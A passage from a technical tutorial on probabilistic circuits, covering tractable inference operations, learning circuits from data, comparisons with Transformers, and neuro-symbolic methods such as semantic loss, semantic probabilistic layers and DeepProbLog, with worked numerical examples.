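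A vtree describes such a division as a tree whose leaves are the variables and whose branching points each split a set of variables into smaller sets. The tree that a sentential decision diagram follows is a vtree. For the admissions features, one vtree first separates E from the rest, then F from W and G, then W from G. A circuit is structured decomposable if all its product nodes over the same variables split them in the same way, so that the circuit follows a single vtree. A circuit that splits {F, W, G} into {F} and {W, G} in one place and into {F, W} and {G} in another is decomposable but not structured decomposable.

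Two smooth and decomposable circuits are compatible if their product nodes over the same variables split those variables in the same way, possibly after regrouping the factors. An algorithm can then compute the expectation recursively over pairs of nodes, one from each circuit. For two product nodes, it multiplies the expectations for the matching children. For two sum nodes, it takes a weighted sum of the expectations for all pairs of children. If it stores the result for each pair, its running time is at most proportional to the product of the two circuit sizes.

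To apply this to the admissions classifier, write it as

E ∧ (¬F ∨ (F ∧ (W ∨ (¬W ∧ G)))).

The innermost part is true for applicants with experience or high grades. Its probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 in the first group and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 in the second, for an average of 0.52. Adding F gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76, and adding E gives P(admit) = 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.456. This is lower than the 0.474 for independent features because experience and high grades tend to occur in the same people, so fewer first-time applicants have at least one of them.

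Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*, prove that without compatibility, multiplying two circuits into one decomposable circuit is #P-hard in general, even if both are deterministic and each follows its own vtree. Some circuits, however, are compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit over the same variables, namely mixtures in which each component treats all the variables as independent. The admissions distribution has this form, with two components. So does the distribution in ordinary weighted model counting when the weights are probabilities, which is why counting on a d-DNNF circuit does not require a vtree.

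### Deriving new algorithms from basic operations

Researchers used to work out a separate algorithm and proof for each question and each type of model. Vergari and colleagues instead treat a question as a sequence of basic operations that each turn circuits into another circuit. For each operation, they establish which properties the input circuits need and which the output circuit has. The last step is a sum or integral of the final circuit over all its inputs, so that circuit must be smooth and decomposable.

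Adding any two circuits takes only one new sum node. Multiplying them requires compatibility. Raising a structured decomposable circuit to a whole-number power is repeated multiplication, and the size of the result can grow exponentially with the power. Determinism avoids this growth. If only one term of a sum is non-zero, then (Σᵢ θᵢpᵢ)ᵃ = Σᵢ θᵢᵃpᵢᵃ, so the new circuit has the same graph with new weights and leaves. This works for every real number a, including −1, as long as the calculation ignores inputs with probability zero. Division is then multiplication by the divisor raised to the power −1. Logarithms also require determinism, because the logarithm of a sum does not generally split into separate terms.

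The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), measures how much a distribution p differs from another distribution q. Computing it combines these operations, since it involves dividing p by q, taking the logarithm, multiplying by p and summing. Working backwards through these steps shows that we can compute the divergence exactly if p and q are compatible and deterministic.

For example, let p be the correlated distribution of W and G, and let q have the same marginals but with W and G independent. Both have deterministic circuits that split on W with weights 0.4 and 0.6. Using natural logarithms, the divergence between their distributions of G is 0.0498 when W is true and 0.0257 when W is false. The total divergence is therefore 0.4 × 0.0498 + 0.6 × 0.0257, or about 0.035.

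Vergari and colleagues used the method to obtain the first exact algorithm on circuits for the Rényi divergences, a family that depends on the sum of p(x)ᵃq(x)¹⁻ᵃ over all inputs. The proof takes a few lines because it only involves checking the two powers and their product. They also show that there are few further basic operations to find, because a continuous function that turns sums or products into sums or products must be linear, a power, a logarithm or an exponential. Exponentials remain hard to handle, because the exponential of a product does not split into exponentials of its factors, and determinism does not help. The largest class they know how to handle consists of mixtures built from exponentials of linear functions.

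These general-purpose algorithms are often slower than specialised ones. On circuits learned from real data sets, a specialised program for computing entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is, was often more than 100 times as fast as the general method. The specialised program for the Kullback–Leibler divergence was usually faster, but on a DNA data set it took 220 seconds while the general method took 65. Multiplying two deterministic circuits produced a circuit only slightly larger than the bigger of the two, far below the theoretical limit on its size.

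The table combines results from Choi and colleagues and from Vergari and colleagues. Its entries apply when the leaves are simple enough for each question. "Linear" means linear in the circuit size, and "product" means the product of two circuit sizes.

| Question | Sufficient properties | Time | If a property is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals, conditionals, means, covariances | Smooth, decomposable | Linear for one marginal | Marginals are #P-hard in general |
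| Most probable complete input | Decomposable, deterministic | Linear | NP-hard in general |
| Most probable values of some variables | Smooth, decomposable, marginally deterministic for those variables | Linear | NP-hard even for naive Bayes |
| Entropy | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | Linear | Without determinism, as hard as proving formulas unsatisfiable |
| Expectation of one circuit under another | Compatible | Product | Multiplying the circuits is #P-hard |
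| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Compatible, both deterministic | Product | #P-hard without determinism |

### Familiar models as circuits

An ordinary mixture model is a circuit with a single sum node. A circuit with many layers can represent far larger mixtures. Suppose there are 20 independent pairs of features, each with a two-group mixture like the one for W and G. Multiplying out the 20 mixtures gives a single mixture with 2²⁰ (more than a million) components, but the circuit needs only 20 sum nodes, 40 small products and one large product.

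A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of observations that depend on a hidden state, which can change at every step. Suppose a student is either prepared or unprepared each term. Both states are equally likely in the first term, and the student stays in the same state from one term to the next with probability 0.8. A prepared student passes the term's test with probability 0.9, and an unprepared student with probability 0.3.

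We build the circuit starting from the last test. A student who is prepared in the first of two terms passes the second test with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. For an unprepared student, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The probability of passing both tests is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.414. If the first result is missing, we set its leaves to 1, and the probability of passing the second test is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.6. The probability of passing the first test is also 0.6, so passing it raises the probability of passing the second from 0.6 to 0.414 / 0.6 = 0.69.

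In a longer sequence, each product node multiplies the probability of one observation by a value for all later observations, so the circuit is decomposable. Each sum node mixes over the possible next states, and all its children cover the same later observations, so the circuit is also smooth. Its vtree separates one observation at a time. With K states and T steps, the circuit has on the order of K² × T edges, although it sums over Kᵀ state sequences. It is not deterministic, because different state sequences can produce the same observations. Including the states as variables makes it deterministic, which lets one find the most probable state sequence for given test results.

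Sum-product networks, which Poon and Domingos introduced in 2011, are smooth and decomposable circuits. The original version allowed weights that do not sum to 1 and required a condition somewhat weaker than decomposability. Peharz proved that normalising the weights takes one pass and leaves the graph and the distribution unchanged, and that restoring decomposability multiplies the size by at most a factor linear in the number of variables.

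Replacing AND with multiplication, OR with addition and each literal with a leaf of value 0 or 1 makes a compiled logical circuit probabilistic. Determinism ensures that the result for a complete input is 0 or 1. Adding weights to the OR gates of a sentential decision diagram turns it into a probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), which is deterministic and structured decomposable and assigns probability 0 to forbidden inputs whatever the weights are. In their 2023 tutorial *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits*, Van den Broeck and Choi remark that probabilistic inference had for 15 years been the main reason AI and database researchers were interested in tractable logical circuits.

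### What other generative models cannot compute

Most well-known generative models also represent a joint distribution, but they support fewer exact calculations. A variational autoencoder draws a random code from a simple distribution and passes it through a neural network, which outputs a distribution over the data. The probability of a complete data point is an integral over all possible codes. The network is non-linear and the code has many dimensions, so in practice one can only estimate a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability.

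Transformers, the networks behind current language models, usually generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They compute the probability of each token given all the earlier ones, and multiplying these gives the exact probability of a complete text. Multiplying only the probabilities of the opening tokens gives the exact probability of that opening, because the probabilities of all its possible continuations add up to 1. Missing tokens make exact answers harder to compute. If we know the first eight tokens but not the ninth, finding the exact distribution of the tenth requires running the network with every possible ninth token, which means 50,000 runs for a vocabulary of that size. Two missing tokens have 2.5 billion possible combinations. Peharz describes marginals and conditionals as challenging for autoregressive models in general, the family that includes these Transformers.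 Normalising flows, which transform a simple distribution by invertible steps, also give exact densities for complete inputs but usually no exact marginals.

Inference in Bayesian networks can also be hard. Computing the probability of a complete input takes linear time, but computing marginals is #P-complete. Networks whose graphs are close to trees are an exception and compile into small circuits.

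These exact calculations can require a very large circuit. Circuits can approximate any distribution as closely as one likes, but some distributions with a compact Bayesian network need an exponentially large circuit. As with compiled formulas, this is unavoidable under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Negative weights can make some circuits exponentially smaller, but one must then ensure that no input receives a negative probability. Peharz, who has worked on circuits for a decade, considers the theoretical case against them inconclusive, since in practice they often compete well with models that do not allow exact inference. The calculations are also exact only for the distribution that the circuit represents. If real applicants do not fall into the two groups assumed here, their admission probability may differ from 0.456.

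## Learning probabilistic circuits from data

The weights and shape of the admissions circuit were given. In practice, an algorithm has to learn both from examples. The usual aim is maximum likelihood, which means finding the circuit that makes the training data most probable. Since a circuit computes the probability of each example exactly, the algorithm can maximize the likelihood directly, rather than a lower bound on it as a variational autoencoder does.

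### Learning the weights

Suppose the training data for the two-group distribution of work experience and high grades, m(W, G), consist of three applicants. One has both experience and high grades, one has only experience, and one has neither. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with an upward pass that computes the value of every node. For the first applicant, the two groups contribute 0.175 and 0.005 to a total of 0.18.

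A downward pass then divides the credit for this total, starting with a credit of 1 at the root. A sum node splits its credit among its children in proportion to what they contributed, and a product node passes its full credit to each child. The credit that reaches an edge is its flow. The first group's flow is 0.175 / 0.18 = 0.97 for the first applicant, 0.80 for the second and 0.16 for the third. EM replaces the group's weight of 0.5 with the average flow, 0.64. It also re-estimates the leaves, weighting each applicant by the flow, so the probability of experience in the first group rises from 0.7 to (0.97 + 0.80) / (0.97 + 0.80 + 0.16) = 0.92. Repeating the two passes never lowers the likelihood, but it can end at a local optimum.

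Full EM reads the whole data set before it changes anything, which is slow for millions of images. A common shortcut processes a small batch and moves every weight a fixed fraction of the way towards its new value. Liu and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, derive a better rule. They show that full EM maximises a linear approximation of the log-likelihood minus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old model and the new one. A small batch contains less information, so they increase the penalty, and the solution is

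new θ ∝ t · θ + α · F.

Here F is the edge's average flow in the batch, α sets the step size, and t is the probability that a random sample from the circuit passes through the sum node. The weights of a node that the batch hardly uses therefore barely change. In the paper's example, a circuit mixes two bell curves and the batch is a single point under the left one. The rule multiplies the step size by 1.9996 for the node responsible for that point and by 0.0004 for the other, whereas the shortcut changes both equally.

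Gradient ascent maximises the same linear approximation but penalises the squared change in the logarithms of the weights, regardless of how much that change affects the distribution. Liu and Van den Broeck report that their method, which later papers call Anemone, converged faster and reached higher likelihoods than earlier EM and gradient methods on ImageNet32, a set of photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. However, EM does not suit every parameter. When Ju (*SymCircuit*, 2026) applied EM to the leaves as well as the sum weights early in training, the log-likelihood fell from −5.37 to −25.30, so he kept EM for the sum weights and used a gradient method for the leaves.

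The result of training also depends on the starting parameters. If both groups of applicants start with equal weights and identical probabilities, every applicant sends half of the flow to each group. Both groups then receive the same update, and W and G stay independent however long training runs. Shao and Liu (2026) prove this for EM and the usual gradient methods in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*. Random starting weights avoid the problem by making the two groups differ from the start.

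### Choosing the structure

LearnSPN, which Gens and Domingos introduced in 2013, builds a circuit from the top down by splitting a table of data. If some columns test as independent of the others, it separates them with a product node. If not, it clusters the rows and creates a sum node weighted by each cluster's share of the rows. On the admissions data, it would first split off E and F, then cluster the applicants because W and G are dependent, and then separate W from G within each cluster. If the clusters matched the two groups, the result would be the circuit above. But LearnSPN never revises a split, so an early mistake stays in the circuit.

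Ju's SymCircuit replaces these greedy choices with a Transformer that writes a circuit token by token. A grammar blocks every token that would break smoothness or decomposability. The Transformer first learns to imitate circuits from LearnSPN and is then trained by reinforcement learning, with the log-likelihood of the data as its reward. A circuit for the small benchmark NLTCS takes 50 to 100 tokens, of which only three to six are real choices, and training on those alone made learning much more efficient. On NLTCS, SymCircuit closed 93% of the gap to the older LearnSPN, which still did better. Ju describes the results on a second data set, with 69 variables, as preliminary.

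For images and text, researchers usually fix the structure in advance with a region graph, which specifies how the circuit divides each set of variables. A quad-tree, for instance, recursively divides an image into quadrants. The structure of a hidden Chow–Liu tree depends more on the data. Researchers first connect the variables in a tree that captures as much pairwise dependence as possible, then put a hidden variable with h states at each position and attach the observed variable to it. The hidden Markov model of a student's test results has the same form, with a chain as its tree.

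A fixed region graph also makes training fast. The circuit can have h nodes for each region and connect each one to all h nodes of the next region, so evaluating a layer becomes multiplication by an h × h matrix. Graphics processors do this efficiently, and such circuits can have millions of parameters.

### Why larger circuits gain less and less

Shao and Liu trained hidden Chow–Liu trees on 16 by 16 crops of ImageNet32 images. Increasing the number of states per hidden variable from 16 to 32 raised the log-likelihood by 97 nats per crop (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but going from 512 to 1,024 added only 13 nats, although each doubling quadruples the number of weights between two hidden variables.

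They traced this to unused capacity. A hidden variable with h states can carry at most log₂ h bits of information between the two parts of the image that it connects, which is 11 bits for 2,048 states. The trained circuits carried 3.62 bits on average, although the images contain at least 8.37 bits of dependence by a neural network's estimate. So the number of states did not limit these circuits, and better training might still improve them a good deal.

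Researchers have tried several ways to get more out of a circuit:

- **Latent variable distillation** uses a neural network as a teacher. In Shao and Liu's version, an algorithm clusters the network's internal features for 200,000 crops, and the clusters supply initial values for the hidden states. Earlier work found that this improved the final fit. With Anemone as the training method, however, a simple random start did better at five of the seven sizes that Shao and Liu tested.
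- **Monarch matrices** replace a full h × h matrix with a product of two sparse ones. For 1,024 states, this can reduce about a million weights to 65,536, which makes room for more states.
- **Squared circuits** allow negative weights and square the output, so that no input gets a negative probability. Subtracting a narrow bell curve from a wide one can then carve a hole in a distribution, which would otherwise take many positive components. Normalising the result means multiplying the circuit by itself, so the circuit has to follow a vtree, and the cost grows with the square of its size.
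- **Continuous mixtures** replace the sum over a few groups with an integral over a continuous hidden variable. In practice, a numerical approximation evaluates the integral at a fixed set of points, which gives an ordinary circuit again.

The table shows results on ImageNet32 for circuits with 512 units or states. Bits per dimension is the average number of bits that an ideal compressor based on the model would need per colour value, so lower is better. Shao and Liu took the first four results from a 2024 paper by Gala and colleagues.

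| Circuit | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Quad-tree | 5.286 |
| Quad-tree, from a continuous mixture | 5.196 |
| Quad-graph | 5.255 |
| Quad-graph, from a continuous mixture | 5.085 |
| Hidden Chow–Liu tree, random start | 4.648 |
| The same, with a selected tree and start | 4.637 |

The hidden Chow–Liu trees do best even though they treat the four quadrants of an image as independent. They were also trained for up to 500 passes through the data, compared with at most 50 for the other circuits, so the table does not show which change helped. Neural models do much better. In 2021, Kingma and colleagues reported 3.72 bits for a diffusion model on ImageNet images of this size, though with different preprocessing.

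### The output bottleneck in language models

Circuits are also behind on text, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, tried to find out why. They treat a circuit and a Transformer alike, as functions that turn the text so far into a distribution over the next token. In a circuit, this distribution is a mixture over hidden states z:

p(next token | text) = Σ_z p(z | text) · p(next token | z).

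A mixture can never give a token a higher probability than the state that favours it most, and each state can give more than half of its probability to only one token. A model with 128 states can therefore predict at most 128 different tokens with more than 50% probability, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, yet the next token in real text is often nearly certain. A Transformer avoids this limit by computing an unrestricted score (a logit) for each token, then using the softmax function to exponentiate the scores and scale them to add up to 1. Even with an internal vector of two numbers, large enough scores can give most of the probability to any one of thousands of tokens.

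To test whether this matters in practice, Zhao and colleagues swapped the output layers of the two kinds of model. Their Logit-HMM computes the hidden-state probabilities of a hidden Markov model (HMM) and feeds their logarithms to a linear layer with a softmax. Their Prob-Transformer turns the Transformer's final vector into mixture weights over a set of learned distributions.

| Model | Reads the text with | Predicts with | Parameters at size 128 |
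|---|---|---|---|
| HMM | Hidden states | Mixture | 6.45 million |
| Logit-HMM | Hidden states | Softmax | 12.93 million |
| Prob-Transformer | Attention | Mixture | 13.27 million |
| Transformer | Attention | Softmax | 13.27 million |

They trained all four on 17,736 sequences of 64 tokens from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and on 200,000 sequences of 128 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of text from Wikipedia. The number of hidden states, or the length of the Transformer's vector, ranged from 8 to 128. The paper only plots the losses, but the order is clear. On both data sets, each softmax model beat the mixture model of its own family. On the Penn Treebank, the Logit-HMM did about as well as the Transformer. On WikiText-103, the Logit-HMM beat the HMM and even the Prob-Transformer but did worse than the Transformer.

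The HMM has only half as many parameters as the Logit-HMM, which may explain part of the difference between them. The two Transformers are the same size, so size does not confound their comparison. All the models are tiny (the Transformers have only two layers), so the near tie on the Penn Treebank is weak evidence about large language models. The Logit-HMM also loses the main advantage of a circuit. Its softmax is not a weighted sum, so we can no longer sum out a missing token by setting leaves to 1.

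### The cost of fixed routing

The remaining gap on WikiText-103 suggests a second bottleneck, in how a model combines information from different parts of the text. A circuit that follows a vtree combines tokens in the same order for every input, whereas in a Transformer, which tokens attention combines depends on the input.

Zhao and colleagues measure the ability to combine information by separation rank. For a division of the variables into sets A and B, the separation rank of a function f is the smallest R for which

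f(A, B) = g₁(A) · h₁(B) + … + g_R(A) · h_R(B).

The rank is 1 if A and B are independent, and 2 for the two-group distribution of W and G. Zhao and colleagues claim that every circuit with a vtree has some division, aligned with that vtree, on which the logarithm of its rank is on the order of T log d, where T is the number of variables and d is the circuit's width. For a Transformer of width d that is not too deep, they cite d log d. The two are similar when T is close to d, so they conclude that circuits can match Transformers on such divisions. However, their proof gives only an upper bound on the circuit's rank. They prove that a circuit reaches its bound only for a division that separates a single subtree from the rest, where the rank is at most d and its logarithm is therefore at most log d.

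Their experiment with artificial data is more convincing. In one data set, each random token appears twice in a row. In the other, the second half of the sequence repeats the first half. They trained two circuits with the same balanced tree but different leaf orders, so one circuit paired neighbouring tokens and the other paired each token with its distant copy. The table gives the average loss per token in nats.

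| Data | Circuit pairing neighbours | Circuit pairing distant copies | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring copies | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant copies | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

A circuit comes close to the Transformer with the right vtree, but its loss doubles with the wrong one. Real text contains both kinds of dependence, but how much fixed routing raises the loss there is less clear. When Zhao and colleagues forced Transformers to follow a fixed tree, the loss on the Penn Treebank rose only from 3.818 to 3.827 or 3.871, depending on the tree.

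One remedy is to drop the single vtree and require only decomposability. Zhao and colleagues prove that this makes circuits strictly more expressive. Suppose two functions A and B each have a small circuit, but no vtree gives small circuits for both. A new function with a switch variable s equals A when s is true and B when s is false. A sum node over the two circuits represents this function compactly. If a small circuit with a single vtree also represented it, fixing s would give small circuits for both A and B with that vtree, a contradiction.

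Learning such circuits is harder. Zhao and colleagues combined circuits with different vtrees under one sum node, either after training each separately or by training the whole mixture from scratch. These are the losses on test data:

| Data | Best circuit with one vtree | Mixture of pre-trained circuits | Mixture trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both artificial patterns | 6.219 | 5.431 | 6.117 |
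| Airline travel queries | 6.975 | 6.779 | 6.755 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 |

The advantage is large on artificial data and vanishes on the Penn Treebank. The circuits used on the Treebank had only four or eight nodes per region, so larger ones might benefit more. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to train them well.

Another remedy is to let the input decide which branch of a sum node to use. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2026) gives each branch a central point and sends every input to the branch whose point is nearest. This breaks exact inference, because the borders between regions are usually slanted. With centres at (0, 0) and (1, 1), for example, the border is the line x + y = 1. Whether a value of y belongs to the first branch then depends on x, so the integral over the region no longer splits into one for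 x and one for y. Sidheekh and Natarajan offer two solutions. One places a smaller box inside each region and a larger box around it, which gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probabilities. The other allows only regions that split along the same variables as the circuit, which restores exact inference but limits the regions' shapes. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept.

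### Main model or helper

Whether these gaps matter depends on the data and the questions a user wants to ask. For tabular data, a circuit can be a good main model. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) cites work by Scassola and colleagues showing that TabPC, a tree-structured circuit, matches or beats diffusion models on standard benchmarks for generating tabular data, with a fraction of the compute. A user who also needs exact answers when values are missing therefore has little reason to prefer a diffusion model.

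For text and photographs, a circuit on its own allows exact inference but is a clearly worse model than a neural network. It makes more sense to generate the output with a neural model and use the circuit to compute quantities that the neural model cannot. Shao and Liu list several such uses. In constrained decoding, a circuit estimates how likely a partial text is to satisfy a requirement once it is complete. Circuits also help to predict several tokens at once, and to represent dependencies between tokens that a diffusion language model fills in at the same time. A circuit used this way must approximate the neural model well on the quantity it computes, even if it cannot write fluent text itself. Maximum likelihood may not be the best way to train it for that, and Shao and Liu cite work from 2026 that trains circuits to match the probabilities that the language model assigns to whole sequences.

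## Training neural networks to respect logical constraints

Circuits can also help a neural network whose outputs must obey known rules. Suppose a network outputs a separate probability that a student will take each of the department's four courses, and we predict every course with a probability above 0.5. If the network gives 0.6 to AI and 0.4 to its prerequisite, the probability course, we predict that the student will take AI without the prerequisite. The usual training objective scores each label separately, so it does nothing specific to prevent this.

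The problem gets worse with more labels. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections removed. The network predicted whether each of the grid's 24 connections belonged to the path. It got 86% of these labels right, but only 7% of its answers formed a valid path between the two points.

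### A penalty during training

Xu and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective, which they call the semantic loss. Treat the network's outputs p₁, …, pₙ as independent probabilities, and draw each label at random accordingly. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the labels satisfy the rule α:

L(α, p) = −log Σ_{x satisfies α} ( Π_{i: xᵢ true} pᵢ ) · ( Π_{i: xᵢ false} (1 − pᵢ) ).

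The sum is a weighted model count. Suppose the rule is that exactly one of three labels is true, and the outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three permitted combinations have these probabilities:

- only the first label is true: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- only the second is true: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only the third is true: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The probabilities add up to 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582, or about 0.54. Outputs of 1, 0 and 0 would have zero loss, and so would 0, 1 and 0, because the loss depends only on whether the outputs satisfy the rule, not on which label is correct.

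For larger rules, one compiles the formula into a decomposable and deterministic circuit. An upward pass gives the probability, here 0.582, and a downward pass gives its gradient, each in time linear in the size of the circuit. The downward pass starts with 1 at the root. A sum node passes the value it receives to each child unchanged, and a product node passes each child the value it receives times the other children's values from the upward pass. The leaf for "label 1 is true" receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The leaf for "label 1 is false" occurs in two branches and receives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Raising p₁ increases the value of the first leaf and decreases that of the second by the same amount, so the derivative of the probability with respect to p₁ is 0.72 − 0.26 = 0.46. For p₂ and p₃ it is −0.39 and −0.38. Dividing by −0.582 gives −0.79, 0.67 and 0.65 as the derivatives of the loss,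 which ordinary backpropagation then carries through the network. Training therefore pushes the first output up and the other two down.

Logically equivalent formulas always have the same semantic loss. They can have different penalties under fuzzy logic, which replaces AND and OR with arithmetic on degrees of truth. For example, if AND means multiplication and A is true to degree 0.7, then the equivalent formula A ∧ A is true only to degree 0.49. When Xu and colleagues tried a fuzzy version of the exactly-one rule, one reasonable way of writing it gave a constant value, so a network could learn nothing from it.

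The exactly-one rule is useful when most training data are unlabelled, because it pushes the network towards a confident prediction on every example. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and the rest unlabelled, the semantic loss raised test accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. But a standard penalty on uncertain predictions, which involves no logic, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain probably came from encouraging confident predictions. The grid paths are a better test of the logic. There the semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share of completely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%.

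About three in ten answers were still invalid. The penalty acts only during training, so it does not guarantee a valid answer for a new input. However, the developer can discard the circuit after training, so predictions take no longer than they would without the penalty.

### A layer that cannot break the rule

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last layer with one that gives every forbidden combination a probability of exactly zero:

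p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here q is a distribution over the labels y, and the network computes its parameters from the input x. The constraint circuit c is 1 if the labels satisfy the rule and 0 if not, and Z(x) is the sum of q · c over all label combinations. In the example with three labels, Z is 0.582 and the permitted combinations get probabilities of 0.866, 0.093 and 0.041.

If q treats the labels as independent, −log Z is the semantic loss. The layer can do better by using a probabilistic circuit for q, which can represent dependence between labels. That circuit must be compatible with the constraint circuit. A mixture of distributions that each treat the labels as independent is a convenient choice because it is always compatible. Alternatively, the network can put weights directly on the OR gates of the compiled rule, which gives a probabilistic sentential decision diagram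 with different weights for each input.

Finding the most probable output exactly also requires determinism. When it is absent, Ahmed and colleagues replace each sum with a maximum, which may miss the most probable output but still returns one that satisfies the constraints.

They repeated the grid experiment and added a harder one, in which the network is given a terrain map from the video game Warcraft II and must find the easiest route to travel across a 12-by-12 grid. "Entropy" is a version of the semantic loss that also penalises uncertainty. All results are percentages of the test data.

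| Task | Method | Whole path correct | Valid path | Single labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 grid | Independent outputs | 5.6 | 7.0 | 85.9 |
| 4-by-4 grid | Semantic loss | 28.5 | 75.2 | 83.1 |
| 4-by-4 grid | Semantic loss with entropy | 30.1 | 91.6 | 83.0 |
| 4-by-4 grid | Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6 | 100 | 88.5 |
| Warcraft | Independent outputs | 55.0 | 56.9 | 97.7 |
| Warcraft | Semantic loss | 59.4 | 61.2 | 97.7 |
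| Warcraft | Semantic probabilistic layer | 78.2 | 100 | 96.3 |

The layer finds the correct path much more often, which is more informative than the validity of its paths, since that is guaranteed by construction. On the Warcraft maps, it gets slightly fewer individual labels right because a wrong answer is now a complete alternative route rather than the correct route with a gap. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the total weight of these alternative routes is nearly as low as that of the best one.

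They also tested the layer on 12 data sets whose 56 to 4,130 classes form a hierarchy, where for instance every cat must also be an animal. On 11 of the 12, it got all labels right significantly more often than an earlier layer designed for hierarchies, which also guarantees consistency. For example, it got all labels right for 58.7% of microalgae images, compared with 48.2% for the earlier layer.

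The guarantee depends on compiling the rule into a circuit of manageable size and keeping that circuit for as long as the model is in use. Compilation helps a great deal with the Warcraft paths, because listing every permitted path would take trillions of clauses.

### Logic programs that take a network's outputs as facts

In the path examples, the rule restricts the network's own answer, but in other tasks it relates what the network recognises to the desired answer. For example, a program could use a network to read two handwritten digits and ordinary arithmetic to add them.

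*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends the programming language ProbLog, in which a program consists of logical rules and facts with probabilities, so that a neural network can supply some of the probabilities. The program for adding the numbers shown in two images needs one such network and one rule, which says that the sum of images X and Y is N₁ + N₂ if X shows N₁ and Y shows N₂. Unlike the semantic loss, which accepts only propositional formulas, DeepProbLog allows rules to contain variables (*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, 2024), so the same rule covers every pair of images.

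To answer a question, the program collects the relevant rule instances, turns them into a Boolean formula and compiles that into a sentential decision diagram. Suppose the network gives the first image probabilities of 0.8 for a 0 and 0.1 for a 1, and the second image 0.2 and 0.6. Two digits add up to 1 only as 0 + 1 or 1 + 0, so the probability that the sum is 1 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. The derivative of this probability with respect to the probability that the first image shows 0 is 0.6, and the corresponding derivative for 1 is 0.2. The network's probabilities for an image add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. If the training data give the sum as 1, training raises the probability that the first image shows 0, which has the larger derivative, and lowers the probability that it shows 1. The network can therefore learn to read digits from sums alone.

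A longer version of the paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), compares this program with a convolutional network that takes both images as input and predicts one of the 19 possible sums. The table shows their accuracy on test data.

| Training examples | Convolutional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

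DeepProbLog is given the rule for addition and only has to learn to recognise ten digits, whereas the convolutional network has to learn addition from the 100 possible pairs of digits. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of having a correct rule, which is greatest when data are scarce. With 300 examples, though, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Its trained digit recogniser can also be reused for new tasks. Given a new rule and no further training, it added two-digit numbers with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for a convolutional network trained on 15,000 such sums.

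### When exact counting takes too long

Two six-digit numbers can add up to 999,999 in a million ways. A formula that lists them separately is large before compilation starts, and in the worst case no compiler can make it small. Some systems therefore calculate only part of the sum. Scallop, for instance, keeps the k most probable derivations of each answer. In the example above, keeping one derivation gives 0.48 instead of the exact value, 0.50. For a program like this one, the result is never too high, but the network learns nothing from the dropped derivations. Another system, A-NeSI, trains a second neural network to predict the result of the exact calculation.

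Two further designs avoid the sum. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the exact methods. Logic Tensor Networks translate the rule into fuzzy logic. This is fast, but for some rules the outputs that best satisfy the fuzzy version do not correspond to any solution of the original. Abductive learning looks for the reading closest to the network's current one that would explain the known answer, and uses it as a training label. If the network reads two images as 3 and 4 but the known sum is 8, it might be trained on 3 and 5. Abductive learning can use any solver and keeps the rule's meaning intact. However, Marconato and colleagues report that both designs get stuck in poor local optima more often than methods based on exact probabilities.

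### Right answers from wrong concepts

The digits in the addition program are concepts, intermediate properties that the network has to recognise even though the training data do not label them. A network can give correct answers while getting the concepts wrong, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose each training image shows two binary digits and is labeled only with their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are equal. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every label right, because flipping both digits never changes whether they differ. Training on more images labeled this way would not correct the misreading, even with a perfectly accurate XOR rule.

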